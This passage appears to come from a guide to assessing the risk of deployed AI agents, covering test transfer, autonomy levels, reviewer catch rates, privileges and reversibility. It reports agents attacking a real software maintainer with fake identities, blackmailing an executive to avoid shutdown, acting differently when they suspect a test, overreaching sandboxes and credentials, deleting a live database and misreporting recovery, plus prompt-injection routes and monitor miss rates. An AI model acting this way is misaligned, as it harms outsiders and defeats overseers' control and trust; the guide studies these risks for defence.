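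The safeguards also differ between tests and products. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A deployer should find out which of those safeguards its product includes before it uses such a result. A more direct method is for the deployer to run the same planted instructions against its own agent in both settings, with its safeguards on, and report the result for one attempt and for many.

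### Connection to live systems

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. An agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI tools might read them, so hostile text can now come from AI agents as well as people.

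Without the connection, the agent couldn't have reached the maintainer. But AISI enabled internet access for the whole exercise, so there are no runs without it for comparison, and the 8% rate of such behaviour doesn't measure the effect of access.

The models behaved differently in the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. As OpenAI points out, the prompt named the networks that agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

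AISI then built a fully simulated test of the same kind of behaviour, again with the classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but on a smaller set of tests (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). Astra and Sol were tested in the same setting, so the ratio of 4.6 between their rates reflects a difference between models and isn't a modifier for context.

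The ratio may not hold in other settings. OpenAI tested its models in realistic browsing and office environments, and reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the two tests count different behaviours. But if both results are right, Astra is riskier than Sol in a hacking exercise and safer in an office. An assessor would then need a figure for each combination of model and setting, because multiplying separate factors for the two would give the wrong answer.

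AISI varied one part of the context by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It also often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. In a company where a person answers such questions, that person might have stopped the attack, so the simulation better represents deployments where nobody reads the agent's questions.

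AI models seem less likely to exceed their limits when those limits are written down. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether Claude models would use resources outside their permitted environment to finish routine tasks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that stating the environment's rules reduced the attempts. The test environments had deliberately weak security, so the reduction may differ in a well-secured system.

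Agents in ordinary deployments are rarely asked to break into anything, and their unintended actions are likely to be milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

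The assessor should also check which connections exist, since the design documents may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error had left a third-party test environment online.

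### Number of users and actions

Higher volume leads to more errors and makes a clean test less reassuring. If an agent completes 1,000 representative test tasks without a harmful error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At 50 actions a day in live use, that rate would mean about one error a week, so the test result might satisfy a small office. At 5,000 actions a day, it would mean 15 errors a day, and the same result would be nearly useless to a national service.

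The number of users affects risk separately from the number of actions. Requests from the public vary more than those from a single accounts department, because they include odd phrasing, foreign currencies and a few deliberate attempts to cause trouble. The likelihood of an error per action can therefore rise when a company opens a staff tool to customers, even if the total volume stays the same, and a pilot with employees won't reveal the increase.

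Volume can also raise severity when many errors arrive together. If a faulty update cancels five appointments, a receptionist can rebook them in an afternoon, but if it cancels 5,000, some patients will wait weeks. The same error then harms each patient more than it would have alone, because the hospital's capacity to fix errors hasn't grown with their number. An assessor who has already counted volume under frequency can still count this effect, because it changes the harm from each error rather than the number of errors.

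### Carrying a test rate into deployment

Even a test that matches the deployment's sector, inputs and volume may mislead, because models sometimes behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment gave models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

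This suggests that tests understate the danger. If the model made such a remark in half the runs of a test, the measured blackmail rate would be about 31%, while the rate in real use might be 55%. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control it, so something else in those runs may have produced both the remark and the restraint.

AISI's follow-up to the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had described its real targets as simulated, did control the evidence the model saw. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools, or asked it directly about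 the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

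The two studies imply opposite corrections to a rate measured in tests. In Anthropic's study, a remark that the situation was a test was associated with better behaviour. In AISI's, Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by claiming they were simulated. The likely explanation is that "this is a test" can mean either that someone is judging the model's conduct or that nobody real can get hurt. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone might be evaluating its alignment.

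There is no standard factor for adjusting a test rate to account for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model said the situation was simulated. Good behaviour should be interpreted more cautiously. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister version Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

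The choice of tasks also changes the rate. The rate for Mythos 5 was 25.8% in Siren, which used routine tasks, while most of the scenarios behind the 39% figure had no solution inside the permitted area. The tests may differ in other ways too, but an assessor who had seen only one of them would have no reason to doubt its figure.

Some evaluators now measure test awareness directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both whether models sabotage safety research and how well they distinguish evaluation from deployment. A low rate of misbehaviour is more convincing when test awareness has also been measured.

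### Rating context when no measurement fits

Most deployments have no matching test. Assessors can instead take the closest measurement, list how it differs from the deployment, and work out whether each difference raises or lowers the estimate. This is better than giving in to the temptation to write "medium", which looks like a finding even when there is no data behind it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI lists many differences between that network and a real one, which matter to the many companies that will want to apply the result to themselves. The directions below assume an attacker who uses a similar model against a typical company.

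| Difference from the test | Likely effect on the attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| The company has security staff who respond to alarms | Lower |
| The company has no router error like the one that gave the models a shortcut | Lower |
| The company uses Windows protections that AISI had to turn off | Lower |
| The company has real users and neglected old systems | Higher |
| A person guides the model, or the attacker has a bigger budget | Higher |
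| The company relies on cloud services for logins | Unclear |

The list doesn't yield a number, but it does show that "100% in the test" is neither a forecast for the company nor a safe upper limit for weaker networks and better-equipped attackers. It also shows what to find out next, such as whether the company has security staff. If it has none, the first row doesn't justify a lower estimate.

When no test closely matches the deployment, the assessor can use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest a rate. Suppose a hospital wants to use the appointment agent in its memory clinic, where nobody has tried it. The hospital's records show that human clerks wrongly cancel 1 appointment in 2,000 changes. A chain of dental practices that uses the same agent reports 1 in 500. Averaging the two rates would hide their difference, so the assessor keeps both. Messages from patients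 with dementia are probably harder to interpret than those from dental patients, so the assessor doubles the dental rate to 1 in 250 and uses that as the upper end of the range.

The clinic makes 10,000 changes a year, which gives 5 to 40 wrong cancellations. Staff who know the patients think that 40% to 80% of those affected wouldn't notice in time, so the estimate is 2 to 32 missed appointments a year.

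The error rate accounts for a factor of eight in this range, and the share of patients who don't notice accounts for only a factor of two, so the hospital should measure the error rate first. It could run a month's trial in which a clerk checks each of about 830 changes before it takes effect. The trial would produce about three errors if the upper rate is right, and probably none if the lower rate is right.

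The assessor should write down the assumptions behind the range specifically enough that someone could later find them false: the clinic makes no more than 10,000 changes a year, every patient or carer gets a text message about each cancellation, and the agent handles only written messages. The same applies if the assessment uses severity or likelihood levels instead of numbers. A rating of "level 2 or 3, depending on whether carers receive the messages" is more useful than "2.5" because the hospital can see what to check.

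## Autonomy and human oversight

The clerk who checks each change in the hospital's trial stops some wrong cancellations before they reach patients, although her checks don't improve the agent itself. When the trial ends, the hospital must decide whether she keeps checking every change, checks only cancellations, or reads a log at the end of the day. That decision sets how much autonomy the agent has, and it doesn't require changing the model.

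Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask its user before every action, while a program that can only run calculations has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is what an agent's tools allow it to do. An assessor would record agency as privilege.

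Users and vendors, as well as the designer, affect how much an agent does without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August an automated check replaces user approval of each command in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or company has chosen otherwise. A company's July assessment stating that "a person approves each command" could therefore have been wrong by September even if the company had changed nothing.

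### Five levels, by the user's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by what they leave the user to do. The last column applies these levels to the appointment agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The appointment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on request | The clerk books, and the agent suggests free slots |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over | The clerk handles the complicated patients and can take over any booking |
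| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent plans the week and asks the clerk what to prioritise |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent runs the schedule and asks before it cancels |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent does everything, and the clerk reads the log |

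The levels describe a person's role but don't measure how much protection that role gives. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an agent that tries to earn money. If a level 4 agent fails without a person's help, a safety test may rate it as less dangerous than a level 5 agent. But if it needs only a simple approval, the two carry similar risks.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute, a working copy of its agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent never acts above a stated level. The body would run its own tests and certify that maximum level for one combination of model, tools and environment. A new tool or environment would require renewing the certificate.

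The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for such claims is less convincing. Evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add help until it succeeds often enough, and the least help it needs determines its level. But this mostly measures competence, which they had set out to separate from autonomy. An agent that never consults anyone and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would rate as less autonomous, although nothing restrains it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a method that needs fewer resources, which scores the code that runs the agent for impact and oversight. An inspector can confirm from the code that an approval step exists, but not whether the person at that step stops anything.

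### What more autonomy does to the estimate

Removing the clerk raises the likelihood of harm, because errors she would have stopped now reach patients. It can also raise severity, because errors continue for longer before anyone notices. If a faulty update makes the agent cancel 40 appointments an hour, a clerk who checks every hour finds at most 40 cancelled, while one who reads the log after an eight-hour day finds 320. Here the faulty update is a single harm, and late discovery makes it more severe. An assessor who instead treats each lost appointment as a separate harm would record the effect under frequency, and should not also record it under severity.

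Frequency also rises because an agent that doesn't wait for a person gets through more work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. Anthropic also found that business customers who adopted the mode ship about 25% more code changes. Neither figure measures harm, and busier teams may have been quicker to adopt the mode. But if the error rate per change stays the same, 25% more changes bring 25% more errors. An assessor who considers only how many errors someone catches will miss this increase.

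### Errors over many steps

A long unsupervised run gives an error more chances to occur. The earlier formula for the probability of at least one error in n actions also applies to the n steps of a single task:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 2% over 20 steps, 18% over 200 and 86% over 2,000. An error rate that seems negligible when a person checks the work every 20 steps is serious in a job that runs unchecked overnight.

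But software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes the same mistake ten times in a row each time it misunderstands something, while still averaging one error per 1,000 steps. Two hundred steps then contain only 20 independent chances of error, so the probability of at least one error falls from 18%, the figure for independent errors, to 2%, but each failure brings ten errors. Whether this is better or worse depends on the harm. Ten wrong invoices may cost ten times as much as one, whereas leaking the same contract ten times does little more damage than leaking it once.

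One error can also cause others. An agent that picks the wrong patient record in step 3 may carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong patient. This does not change the chance of a first error, but the later steps add to the damage, so the effect belongs under severity.

Self-correction lowers the risk. If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm, the effective rate falls to 0.02% a step, and the chance of a harmful error over 200 steps falls to about 4%. This helps only with errors that can still be repaired, unlike an email already sent to the wrong person.

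An agent's attempts to recover from an error can be dangerous. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the system for other credentials. An assessor therefore can't assume that persistence makes an agent safer. It is better to measure p over whole tasks, including the agent's attempts to recover, and give no further credit for self-correction.

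### How many errors a person catches

Let the catch rate, c, be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops before they take effect. Harmful errors then get through at a rate of

p(1 − c)

per step. A reviewer who catches 90% reduces the 18% chance over 200 steps to about 2%. The whole value of the approval step is in c, and assessors tend to guess it.

The catch rate c is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer refuses. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that the first factor can be well below 100%. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. If harmful actions were spread evenly over sessions, the switched-off prompts alone would limit c to 75%.

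People who did see prompts approved 97% of them. This is weak evidence of careless review, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous. To measure how often people catch dangerous prompts, researchers have to insert one deliberately and count how many people reject it.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

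Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. Both are reasons to expect a higher rate among careful engineers working on live systems. Other experiments found higher rates, but under conditions that made the danger easier to anticipate.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

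| Test | Share of requests that were harmful or out of bounds | Share that reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One planted prompt per tester | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with the user's limits, the history and the consequence | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |

The rates differ too much to average. One likely reason is that people who see a bad request every second or third time stay suspicious, while bad requests are rare in most real deployments. The 14% therefore seems a better starting point for an agent that asks often and is usually right, and the higher figures are closer to what an alert reviewer can do.

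Even within one experiment, how often people refuse an action depends on what it is. In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action refused 79% of the time when the agent tried to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it tried to make an unrequested phone call to the airport. Some who allowed the call probably thought it was a good idea. Actions outside the instructions aren't always harmful, so these figures may understate how well people stop actions they would regret.

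Reviewers do worst when the agent itself misleads them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little automation bias, and expertise evidently doesn't prevent it. The participants weren't deciding on approval prompts, so the 8.6% is not directly comparable with the rates in the table, but the result is still relevant because an approval step usually relies on the agent's own account of what it is about to do.

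The estimate of 0.1 leaks a year for the email agent depends on the worker catching 90% of bad drafts. If the worker does no better than Anthropic's testers, the estimate rises to 0.86, only slightly below the 1 leak a year expected with no review. A short draft is easier to judge than a shell command, so the true rate may well be between 0.1 and 0.86, but none of these experiments supports a 90% catch rate.

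### Whether anyone should build a fully autonomous agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows as they give agents more control. They examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values. For some, such as efficiency, they find both benefits and risks. For accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they find that risks grow because errors cascade through more steps, more data moves without anyone watching, and individually harmless actions combine in harmful ways.

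Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy, where an agent can write and run its own code beyond set limits. As long as developers decide which functions an agent can run, they can block a dangerous one, for example by cutting off communication with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can create a breach that nobody foresaw, and may override human control. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and prefer systems that leave people some control.

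Mitchell and colleagues use "full autonomy" differently from Feng's level 5. The top level in their table only requires a model to create and execute new code. Coding agents do that every day, including those whose users approve each command, which would make them level 4 at most on Feng's scale. The main text adds the condition that the code goes beyond predefined constraints, which makes the argument much stronger.

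Giving up human control arguably adds risk only if that control was working. When an automated check took over the decision from Anthropic's testers, the catch rate rose from 14% to 89%. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference doesn't reliably measure the check's effect. Feng and colleagues add that a person can make the result worse if the material is too complicated to follow, and that level 5 autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

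The reply answers the general claim that each transfer of control adds risk, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim. Anthropic's automated check is itself a limit that people set from outside, and it returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent could get around the check through what it writes, the check's catch rate would be meaningless. A catch rate of 89% is also far too low where a single missed error would be catastrophic.

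Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. They had independent evidence and a reason to look at it, but most approval prompts don't give reviewers both.

### Approval steps that earn more credit

Users cannot judge many of the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the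 script does.

Hossain and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the approval prompt is accurate but leaves out the history. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request breaks the user's rule only because of the rows copied into the file several steps earlier.

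With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of such violations and simpler ones. They stopped 68% when the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original limits and a log of what the agent had done. When the screen combined these facts into one statement of the consequence, they stopped 76%, but with 20 people per version, the gain from 68% could be due to chance. The median decision time also rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and the share of legitimate requests refused rose from 8% to 14%.

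At 33 seconds each, 200 approval prompts take almost two hours to review, and ten take less than six minutes. Nobody will give every step of a long task that much attention, so an agent that depends on careful review has to ask for approval rarely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways to limit these requests. The person can approve a whole plan, the agent can ask only when an action matches a dangerous pattern, or it can ask when its own confidence is low. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but they still show that people read plans. However, approving a plan doesn't protect against an instruction planted in an email that the agent opens later.

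Asking people for approval less often is not enough to make oversight effective. One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. Most had set their rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. The study doesn't establish why, but people who had written a rule may have felt that the system was already handling the problem.

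Watching an agent and interrupting it is a different kind of oversight from approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. It argues that rules shouldn't require approval of every action, because what matters is that people are able to intervene. That is reasonable for work that can be undone. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so the 9% figure isn't evidence that they catch dangerous actions. Intervening after an action can only limit the damage, so monitoring usually lowers the estimate of severity, by shortening the time until someone notices a problem, and it doesn't lower the estimate at all for an email that has already been sent.

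Automated checks make it possible to ask people less often, but they miss some cases too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. For high-stakes infrastructure, Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check.

An assessor also cannot assume that human review and an automated check fail independently. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people stopped 14% of all the commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those that the automated check let through, so they were more likely to miss a command if the check had missed it too. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

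A deployer can measure its own reviewers' catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a prompt's text with a dangerous request that can't run. If reviewers refuse 30 of 40 planted requests, the catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. The planted requests must stay rare, or the reviewers will start looking for them and the measured rate will be too high.

### One rating for each type of action

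A single autonomy level for a whole agent doesn't show how much autonomy it has over the actions that could do the most harm. Anthropic estimates that a human is involved in some way in at most 73% of the tool calls made by its business customers' agents, and that 0.8% of the calls are irreversible. An assessor can't tell from these figures whether a human is involved in the irreversible calls. For example, an agent could ask for approval of 99% of its actions and still send every payment without approval.

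The assessor should list the types of action and rate each one. Stanford's guidance on agents, *Know Your Risks*, recommends the lowest autonomy that meets the need and requires a person's approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to official records. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the system blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

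Suppose the email agent sends 10,000 messages a year to existing contacts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and 200 to new outside addresses, of which 1% are harmful. A worker currently has to approve all 10,200 and, because of fatigue, catches only 10% of the harmful ones. The company is considering an automated check for messages to existing contacts and, for messages to new addresses, a detailed prompt that shows where any attachment came from.

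| Type of action | Harmful messages a year | Get through if the worker approves everything | Get through under separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to an existing contact | 10 | 9 | 2 (automated check catches 80%) |
| Send to a new outside address | 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 (worker with a detailed prompt catches 75%) |
| Total | 12 | 10.8 | 2.5 |

The worker now reviews 200 messages instead of 10,200, and the company is safer as a result. The message volumes and error rates are invented, and the catch rates only roughly follow the experiments. The 75% catch rate comes from people who knew half the requests might be bad. If the worker catches only 40% of bad requests when one request in a hundred is bad, the total rises to 3.2, still less than a third of the present figure.

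The invoice case shows a limit of this method. "Send to an existing contact" is a low-risk type of action only until the agent has read something that the contact must not see. The company could make the rating depend on what the agent has already done in the task, so that any message goes to the worker if the agent has opened the contract archive.

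## Privilege, tools and reversibility

An agent's privileges limit how severe a harm it can cause. An agent that can't open a contract archive, for example, can't leak the contracts in it, however badly it behaves. The worst outcome depends on what the agent can reach with its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept from it), either directly or through other systems. An assessor can work out that limit without knowing how often the model makes mistakes, which is usually much harder to find out.

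The limit holds only if the assessor counts every credential the agent could use. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database with a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task.

### The parts of privilege

Permission to change data is more dangerous than permission to read it in a booking system, but for secrets the greater danger is reading. Read access can also turn into write access, because an agent that finds an administrator's password in a file can do whatever the administrator can.

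The breadth of an agent's access also affects the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other security agencies co-wrote, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Tools can also have too much authority. In another example, an update agent has write access across the file system so that it can install patches. When an employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

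The employee had no right to delete those logs. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them. A company can avoid it by running the agent under the user's own login, but the agent can then do everything the user can, so a finance director's scheduling assistant could approve payments. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

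Permissions can also change while the agent runs. The agent may keep a temporary credential after finishing the job it was for, or a system may check the agent's permissions only at start-up and continue to accept them long after someone has withdrawn them. The assessor should record the widest permissions the agent can obtain at any point.

Finally, an agent can act through other agents that carry out its requests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several agents in a company may combine. An email agent that can't make payments itself may be able to write to an accounts agent and request one.

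Privilege has some effect on likelihood too, because agents don't always choose the narrowest tool that would do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. The researchers also made low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks while an untried low-privilege one remained. GPT-5.2 did so in less than 10% of tasks, mostly after trying two low-privilege tools (35 tasks) rather than one (13) or none (5).

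Some of those switches look reasonable, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also try a more powerful one. The failures were artificial, so the rates may be too high for systems whose tools rarely fail, and newer models may do better. But *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, also finds that models choose needlessly broad tools under ordinary conditions, with no attacker involved. An assessor therefore can't assume that a model will avoid a powerful tool when a weaker one is available.

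### Tracing one agent's reach

After its upgrade, the email agent can send mail and read the whole archive. The assessor starts by listing the agent's credentials, including any that the company never meant to give it but left in files or old messages it can read. The assessor then looks up what the issuing system allows each one to do, because a token's intended purpose doesn't limit its permissions.

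Next, the assessor lists the agent's tools and the most damaging request each would accept. The assessor then lists every person, system or agent that acts on what this agent writes, adds what those can reach, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. Finally, the assessor marks the worst action for each entry and whether anyone could undo it.

| What the agent can use | Where it leads | Worst action | Can anyone undo it? |
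|---|---|---|---|
| The archive, and permission to send mail | Any outside address | Sends the contracts to a competitor | No |
| The worker's inbox, where password-reset links arrive | Every service that resets passwords by email, including the customer database | Forwards a reset link to a stranger, who copies and deletes the records | The deletion perhaps, the copying no |
| Permission to write to colleagues | The accounts agent, which pays invoices from staff addresses | Has a false invoice paid | Only if the bank can recall the money |
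| A test server's password in an old message | A developer who would log in if asked | Has the test data deleted | Yes, within an hour |

The password reset link is an easily overlooked route to the customer database. The company gave the agent no access to the database, but a stranger can request a password reset in the worker's name and plant an instruction that makes the agent forward the link. Hiding reset messages from the agent would remove this route and leave the agent almost as useful.

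A trace shows what could happen but gives little information about how probable it is. The false invoice succeeds only if the agent obeys a planted instruction, the accounts agent accepts the invoice, and nobody notices. The assessor should write a base scenario for each serious line and estimate each one separately. An assessor who instead combines the severity of an agent's worst line with the likelihood of its most common mistake will rate nearly every agent with an inbox as intolerable.

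### How far an action can be undone

The same permission can cover some actions that are easy to reverse and others that are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, an agent with write access to a mailbox can move a message to the wrong folder or delete it permanently. A risk assessment therefore needs a separate entry for reversibility.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines an action a as reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹, such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn this into three practical conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email sent to a competitor fails the last condition even if the company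 later deletes every stored copy.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The scale below loosely follows theirs, with examples for the email agent.

| Level | Recovery | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to undo | Searches the archive |
| 1 | Exact and immediate | Moves a message to the wrong folder |
| 2 | Complete except for a small difference that the user accepts | Cancels an internal meeting, which the worker then rebooks |
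| 3 | Slow, partial or dependent on someone else | Deletes messages that the IT department may be able to restore |
| 4 | None | Sends a contract to a competitor |

People find it hard to agree on such ratings. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools from their registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the registry's and 67 were higher. The reasons included different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. A rating is therefore easier to check when the assessor also writes down who would reverse the action, from which copy, and how long that would take. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, works out the recovery steps so that a person can inspect them before approving the action.

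An action also becomes harder to undo as time passes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then simulated a colleague's later edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. The same mistake may be at level 1 if a company notices it after a minute and at level 3 if it notices after a week.

For harms with a price, an assessor can calculate the effect on severity. Let S be the loss if nobody recovers anything, r the probability of recovery, and k the share of the loss that occurs even if recovery succeeds. The expected loss from one incident is

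S × (1 − r + rk)

Suppose a booking database is worth €500,000, the backup works with 90% probability, and the day spent restoring the database costs €40,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × €500,000 + 0.9 × €40,000, or €86,000. If the agent can delete the backup along with the database, the probability of recovery falls to zero and the expected loss is the full €500,000. A backup therefore counts in the estimate only if the agent can't delete it with any credential it holds or could find.

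### Three deletions of live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and running apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

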